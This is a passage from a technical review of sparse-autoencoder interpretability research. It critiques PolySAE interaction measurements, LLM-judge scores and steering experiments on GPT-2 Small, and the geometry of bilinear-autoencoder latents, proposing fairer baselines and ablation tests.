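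They tested whether these strengths merely reflect which latents tend to be active together. Using a PolySAE trained on GPT-2 Small with TopK, they counted the tokens in one million web texts on which both latents of a pair were among the 64 active ones. Across pairs, interaction strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with this count, while the covariance between the latents of an ordinary SAE had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence. They conclude that the interactions PolySAE learns are largely independent of how often latents are active together.

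The first number describes weights and the second describes activations, so they are not directly comparable. Covariance measures how latents vary together, so a high correlation with co-occurrence is almost guaranteed. If latents could only be 0 or 1, the covariance of a pair would be the fraction of tokens on which both are on, minus the product of their individual fractions. For two latents that are each on for 1% of tokens and both on for 0.5%, this is 0.005 − 0.0001 = 0.0049, which is nearly the co-occurrence rate. The figure of 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary SAE has learned.

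A fair baseline for PolySAE's correlation of 0.06 between interaction strength and co-occurrence would also be computed from weights. One option is to correlate the absolute cosine similarity between atoms d_i and d_j of an ordinary SAE with co-occurrence over all pairs. If that correlation were also near zero, PolySAE's result would not distinguish it from a linear dictionary. Another useful baseline is a PolySAE with random weights, whose interaction strengths should be almost unrelated to co-occurrence, so a correlation of 0.06 is compatible with both learned composition and noise.

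Alternatively, both sides of the comparison could use activations. The average size of a pair's contribution to PolySAE's output is 2|λ₂| ‖B_ij‖ times the average of z_i z_j over a text. One could correlate this with co-occurrence and compare the result with the 0.82 for covariance. The correlation would probably be much higher than 0.06, because a pair that never occurs together contributes nothing. This measure would also account for the scale of the latents, which interaction strength ignores. A latent with large typical values can have a large effect even when B_ij is small.

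PolySAE's weight sharing may also dilute the correlation. Every pair of latents has an interaction vector, but many of the dictionary's 134 million pairs may never be active together. Training never uses those pairs' vectors, so their lengths are side effects of the factors learned for other pairs.

An interaction between "star" and "coffee" can only help on tokens where both latents are active, so useful interactions should be confined to pairs that co-occur. Complete independence between interaction strength and co-occurrence would therefore not be a sign of composition. Among pairs that do co-occur, the strongest interactions could still belong to rare but meaningful combinations. Measuring the correlation only among pairs that co-occur at least, say, 100 times would test this more directly.

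## Inspection and steering: whether the learned interactions are meaningful and causal

A decoder's weights give the strength of every interaction, but a strong interaction could make no sense to a person or have no effect on the language model. Researchers check for meaning by reading the texts on which latents are active. They check for effects by changing activations and observing the model's output.

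### Finding examples like "Starbucks"

Koromilas and colleagues looked for meaningful interactions in a PolySAE and an ordinary SAE trained on GPT-2 Small:

1. They ran both dictionaries on a million web texts and kept the 10,000 latents with the largest total activation, which form about 50 million pairs.
2. They labelled each latent with the tokens that activate it most.
3. They took PolySAE pairs above the 80th percentile of interaction strength and extracted texts in which both latents were active on the same token.
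4. They listed the SAE latents active on that token, leaving out very frequent ones.

Their main example pairs a latent labelled "star, stars" with one labelled "coffee, tea". Both are active on "Starbucks" in a text about adding espresso to beer. The SAE latent listed there is "Apple, Google". Another pair, "field, fields" and "University, school", is active in "Fairfield University".

Koromilas and colleagues selected these examples by hand. Searching 10 million pairs, a fifth of the 50 million, would turn up some apt combinations even if the interaction strengths were random. The comparison with the SAE is also incomplete, because the tables list only one or two of the 64 SAE latents active on each token. A coffee latent could have been active on "Starbucks" as well.

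To find triples, they started with pairs of latents that interact strongly but rarely occur together. To each pair they added the latent with the largest cubic term among the others active on the same token. Some triples include a latent that already stands for the whole concept. For example, the three latents for "IDF", the Israel Defense Forces, are "Army, Force, Navy", "Israel, Israeli, Jewish" and "IDF". PolySAE evidently still has some dedicated latents that interactions should make unnecessary.

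The examples also show only that the latents are active together, which can happen in any SAE. The interaction term adds the vector 2λ₂z_i z_j B_ij to the reconstruction, and this vector could point towards the meaning of "Starbucks", away from it or in an unrelated direction. One could check by comparing the vector with the difference between activations on "Starbucks" and on other words about stars or coffee. None of the published examples includes this comparison.

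### Scores from a model judge

Koromilas and colleagues also tested PolySAE's interactions beyond chosen examples, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They found 292,361 pairs of latents with non-negligible interaction strength, about 0.6% of all candidates, and gave the judge 70,000 of them. For each pair, the judge received both latents' top tokens and some texts in which both were active. It rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each text matched the "composite concept" that the two latents imply. Of these pairs, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. The researchers conclude that PolySAE adds at least 8,550 compositional concepts to its dictionary.

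The judge receives texts in which both latents are active and rates whether each text fits two labels. It does not receive the interaction vector or its strength. Suppose an ordinary SAE has one latent for France and another for wine. A sentence about Bordeaux would activate both and probably get a high score, even though the SAE's decoder has no interaction terms.

The 12% is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, and Koromilas and colleagues report none. One baseline would be PolySAE pairs that interact weakly but occur together just as often. Another would be pairs from the ordinary SAE. If 12% of those pairs also scored above 0.9, the result would show only that individual latents have sensible labels. If only 2% did, it would be good evidence that strong interactions identify meaningful combinations. A check that needs no new scoring is whether the existing scores rise with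 interaction strength across the 70,000 pairs.

The total of 8,550 may also overstate the number of distinct concepts. If a dictionary has separate latents for "coffee" and "espresso", each could form a high-scoring pair with "star", and the two pairs would count as different concepts.

### Steering with the sum of two atoms

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Koromilas and colleagues drew 27 pairs of latents from their examples and wrote 12 prompts for each pair, such as "The controversial cross-border pipeline project is called the". For every pair, they added α(d_i + d_j) at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, where d_i and d_j are the pair's atoms and α sets the strength. They measured the rank of a target token among the model's next-token predictions.

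With PolySAE's atoms, the target ranked higher than without steering in 230 of 324 cases, lower in 3 and the same in 91. The target's average rank over prompts improved for all 27 concepts. PolySAE's atoms beat the ordinary SAE's on 21 of the 27, with an average advantage of 41.5 ranks. That average is hard to interpret because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so moving a target from rank 900 to rank 400 adds 500 to the total without making the model likely to produce it.

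Without steering, GPT-2 named the Trans-Pacific Partnership on the pipeline prompt. When steered with PolySAE's atoms for "Canada" and "oil", it named Keystone XL, the target, and with the SAE's atoms it named the Trans Mountain pipeline. Trans Mountain is also a Canadian oil pipeline, so the SAE's atoms had steered the model toward both concepts, though not to the target.

Other published examples count as successes for PolySAE although the output misses the target. For "Dragon" and "steel" with the target "Iron", steering changed the name of an enemy faction from "Mage" to "Grim Reaper". Some pairs also have different targets in different examples, such as "involved" and "support", which should produce "community" in one and "political" in another. Allowing more than one target per pair makes it easier to find one that fits the output, so the rankings are more convincing if the researchers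 fixed their targets before steering.

The comparison with the SAE may favour PolySAE for two reasons. The concepts come from examples in which PolySAE's latents fit well, and the SAE may have no equally good latents for them. The steering vectors may also differ in length. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) points out that the length of a sum of directions depends on how much they overlap. The sum of two unit-length atoms has length 1.41 if they are perpendicular and 1.73 if they are 60 degrees apart. In one experiment on a Qwen model, a joint coefficient of 500 steered the model about as strongly as a coefficient of 1,000 on a single direction.

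Koromilas and colleagues do not report matching the lengths. In several of their examples, the text steered with SAE atoms is identical to the unsteered text, as one would expect if the steering were too weak. Testing both dictionaries at several equal lengths would settle this.

#### Agreement with a reference direction

A second test compares only directions, so length does not affect it. For each concept, Koromilas and colleagues collected 20 sentences that contain it and 20 that do not. They subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first to get a reference direction. The average cosine similarity between this direction and d_i + d_j was 0.372 for PolySAE and 0.311 for the SAE. PolySAE was closer on 11 concepts and the SAE on 2. Koromilas and colleagues count the other 14 as ties.

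This is modest evidence that PolySAE's atoms fit these concepts better. A cosine of 0.372 means that the sum of the two atoms accounts for about 14% of the reference direction's squared length, compared with about 10% for the SAE. If PolySAE's interaction terms work as intended, the interaction vector should supply part of the remaining 86%, so adding it to d_i + d_j should raise the cosine.

### A test that isolates the interaction

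Both steering tests use d_i + d_j, which belongs to the linear part of the decoder, and omit the interaction vector. The products could therefore have affected the results only by changing which atoms PolySAE learned. In the earlier example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) sum to (1, 1), which is perpendicular to their interaction vector (0.5, −0.5), so steering along the sum would show nothing about what the interaction does.

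Let c_ij = 2λ₂B_ij be the full interaction vector, and let a and b be typical values of the two latents. A direct test would compare three additions to the same activation:

1. The atoms alone, a d_i + b d_j.
2. The atoms plus the interaction, ab c_ij.
3. The atoms plus a control vector of the same length as the interaction.

If c_ij partly points along the atoms, adding it also steers harder in their direction, so the test should use only the part of c_ij that is perpendicular to both atoms. If the second condition then works better than the other two, that would show that the interaction itself pushes the model towards the combined concept.

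*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers the language of a model's output, compares its steering vector with random vectors of equal length. This rules out that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. PolySAE needs a stricter control because all its pairwise interaction vectors are mixtures of the same 64 output vectors. If those 64 vectors affect GPT-2 strongly, almost any interaction vector will have a larger effect than a random vector. A better control would be the interaction vector of an unrelated pair, rescaled to the same length.

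#### Separating the decoder from later layers

One might instead test whether two latents have a larger effect together than separately. But later layers can produce such an effect even with a linear decoder, as Ma and colleagues found for ordinary SAEs. They define the interaction of a pair from the model's score in four conditions:

score(both) − score(i only) − score(j only) + score(neither)

and average it over different choices of the other latents to keep.

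Suppose the score is 0 with neither atom, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. The interaction is then 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, and it comes entirely from later layers. If adding c_ij to both atoms raises the score from 3 to 4.5, the interaction becomes 2.5. The other three scores have not changed, so the decoder contributes 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, the difference between the two scores with both atoms present. Those two scores come from the first two conditions of the steering test.

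Steering can also use values that never occur in real text. A removal test would avoid this. One would subtract z_i z_j c_ij from the activation on the token "Starbucks", leave everything else unchanged, including the reconstruction error, and measure the model's predictions for the following words. If the interaction carries the meaning of the combination, subtracting it should make words about cafés less likely than subtracting a control vector of equal length would.

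The published steering test, like the probing comparison, lacks a linear control. Repeating it with a PolySAE trained without products would show whether the products caused the improvement in PolySAE's atoms.

### Viewing the latents of a bilinear autoencoder

Dooms and colleagues published an online viewer for inspecting all 8,192 latents of a composite bilinear autoencoder trained on layer 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B. For each latent, the viewer takes the three eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and e₃ of W_i with the largest absolute eigenvalues. It plots every sampled activation x at the point (e₁ · x, e₂ · x, e₃ · x) and colours it by the latent's value. It also lists the texts where the latent's value is most positive and most negative.

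It gives the share of the spectrum that the three axes cover. If the eigenvalues are 4, −3, 2 and 1, their absolute values sum to 10 and the largest three sum to 9, so the axes cover 90%. When the share is low, the plot may miss much of what the latent responds to.

Dooms and colleagues describe four common patterns.

| Pattern | Arrangement of the points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cone | Along a line or within a cone | Latent 6885 responds to specific years |
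| Cluster | In separate groups | Latent 1972 responds to references to the USA, with small groups for the tokens in "U.S." |
| Interpolation | One concept lies between others | Latent 2753 places "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol |
| Subset | Related uses have opposite signs | Latent 3021 separates "in" before a time from "in" before a place |

These patterns show that a single latent can group related meanings in a small subspace, but most of the patterns do not require a curved feature. A cone is close to what an ordinary SAE atom represents. Clusters need several dimensions but no curve to connect them. An activation for "drug" could lie between those for coffee and alcohol because it is a weighted sum of their directions.

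Other examples look more clearly curved. In slides from May 2026, Dooms and colleagues show years on one curve, holy people and places on another, and intensity qualifiers on a triangle. The off-centre circle of first digits in the 2025 paper is another example. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that such shapes exist but not how common they are.

#### How the sampling affects the picture

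Because the projection is linear, the plot cannot bend a straight arrangement into a curve, but the choice of points can still create a shape. The viewer samples from about 8 million tokens and weights each point by roughly the fourth power of its distance from the origin, so that the many activations near the origin don't hide the rest. A point twice as far away is about 16 times as likely to appear.

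With this weighting, even a round, featureless cloud would look like a hollow shell. If the points are normally distributed with the same spread in all three directions, their density in the plot is proportional to r⁴e^(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the centre in standard deviations. This density is zero at the centre and largest at r = 2.

The 2025 plots have a similar problem. Dooms and Gauderis showed only the 64,000 most strongly activating of 256,000 inputs, and they warn that leaving out small activations can create an illusory gap. Applying the same selection to random points with the same covariance as the activations, then plotting them, would show which holes and shells come from the sampling. Sampling by distance cannot explain why digits or meanings appear in a sensible order, so order is better evidence of structure than an empty centre.

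#### How common are curved latents?

In 2025, Dooms and Gauderis built candidate groups by combining latents that interact strongly, because they expected such groups to contain multi-dimensional structure. They inspected about 50 candidates and judged by eye that roughly half had nonlinear structure beyond a few straight directions. The search took about an hour. This yield is encouraging for a search method, but it does not imply that half of all latents are curved.

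Both papers also show examples meant to avoid selection bias. The 2025 paper shows the first four latents:

- One combines "world" and "global" with "believe" and "think", two groups that Dooms and Gauderis suspect share a subspace without any deeper connection.
- One responds to a comma followed by "and", with each token alone on either side.
- One is a single direction for conditional clauses, especially "if".
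- One is an off-centre straight direction for "at the".

The 2026 paper calls its six examples random, but they are the first six latents by index after leaving out latents 1 and 4, which are dense, meaning they respond to too many tokens to be interesting. About 10% of all latents are dense. Choosing latents by index is reasonable when the order has no meaning, but leaving out the dense ones makes the dictionary look tidier than it is. Dooms and colleagues describe two of the six as mainly linear and four as clusters.

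These ten descriptions include no circle or other smooth curve. Ten latents from two autoencoders are too few to estimate how often such curves occur, but they suggest that most latents do not look like the featured examples. A larger random sample, rated by people who do not know which dictionary each plot came from, would give a better estimate. The sample should include planes from groups of SAE atoms, which also revealed the weekday circle.

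### Steering along a learned surface

A clear shape in the viewer does not show that the model uses it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for linear probes trained on activations, which partly relied on directions with little effect on the model's output. Restricting the probes to directions with a large effect improved steering by a median of 118% on Gemma and 17% on Llama, and left detection largely intact.

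Neither bilinear autoencoder paper removes its latents from a model or steers with them, and Dooms and colleagues call causal ablation the most fruitful next step. No such test appears to have followed by December 2026. Other work on nonlinear steering includes *MetaSteer* (2026), which learns context-dependent interventions.

Ablation would be the simpler test. X̂ cannot replace an activation, but a researcher can edit the activation along a latent's main eigenvectors. For a single direction d of length one, *Steering the Language Axis* uses

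x′ = x − ((x − μ) · d) d

where μ is the average activation. This sets the position along d to its average and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. Applying it to each main eigenvector would remove the latent's whole subspace. Using the average matters for off-centre shapes, because setting the position to zero could move the activation somewhere it never goes. For latent 6885, predictions about years should suffer more than other predictions, and more than after an equally large edit in a random subspace.

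Ablation can show that a subspace matters, but not that its curvature does. For that, one has to compare a curved path with a straight one. Wurgaft and colleagues made this comparison not only for weekdays, as described earlier, but also for months, letters and ages. They divided each path into 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. They also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities. At each step, they measured how far the output p was from the nearest point q on this output curve:

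distance = −log Σ √(p_i q_i)

The distance is 0 if p and q are identical. If p gives Monday a probability of 1, and q gives Monday and Tuesday 0.5 each, the distance is −log √0.5 ≈ 0.35. A low total along the path means steering produced outputs similar to those the model gives without intervention.

| Concept | Total distance, curved path | Total distance, straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
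| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curved paths to average activations for labelled answers. A bilinear latent could provide a subspace without labels, and its level sets would provide possible paths. On the earlier ellipse, x₁² + 4x₂² = 4, moving from (2, 0) to (0, 1) along (2 cos θ, sin θ) keeps the latent at 4, whereas the straight path lowers it to 2 at the midpoint, (1, 0.5). We would then need to test whether the curved path also gives more natural outputs, passes through the concepts in the right order and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

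Dooms and colleagues suggest that knowing the geometry from the weights could guarantee that steering stays on the manifold. But the weights can guarantee only that the latent's value stays constant, and in a space of 1,024 dimensions, most points with a given value don't correspond to any real text. Even in the right plane, the activations may form a few clusters on the ellipse with nothing in between, as the weekdays seem to do. A researcher would still need data to find out which parts of a level set the model uses.

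The fairest baseline would therefore be a linear method that uses the same data. It could take the plane from a group of SAE atoms and steer in short straight segments through the average activations of successive concepts, as in the earlier temperature experiment. If steering along the bilinear path produced outputs no more natural than this baseline's, the quadratic latent would still be useful for finding the plane, but its curvature would not improve control over the model.
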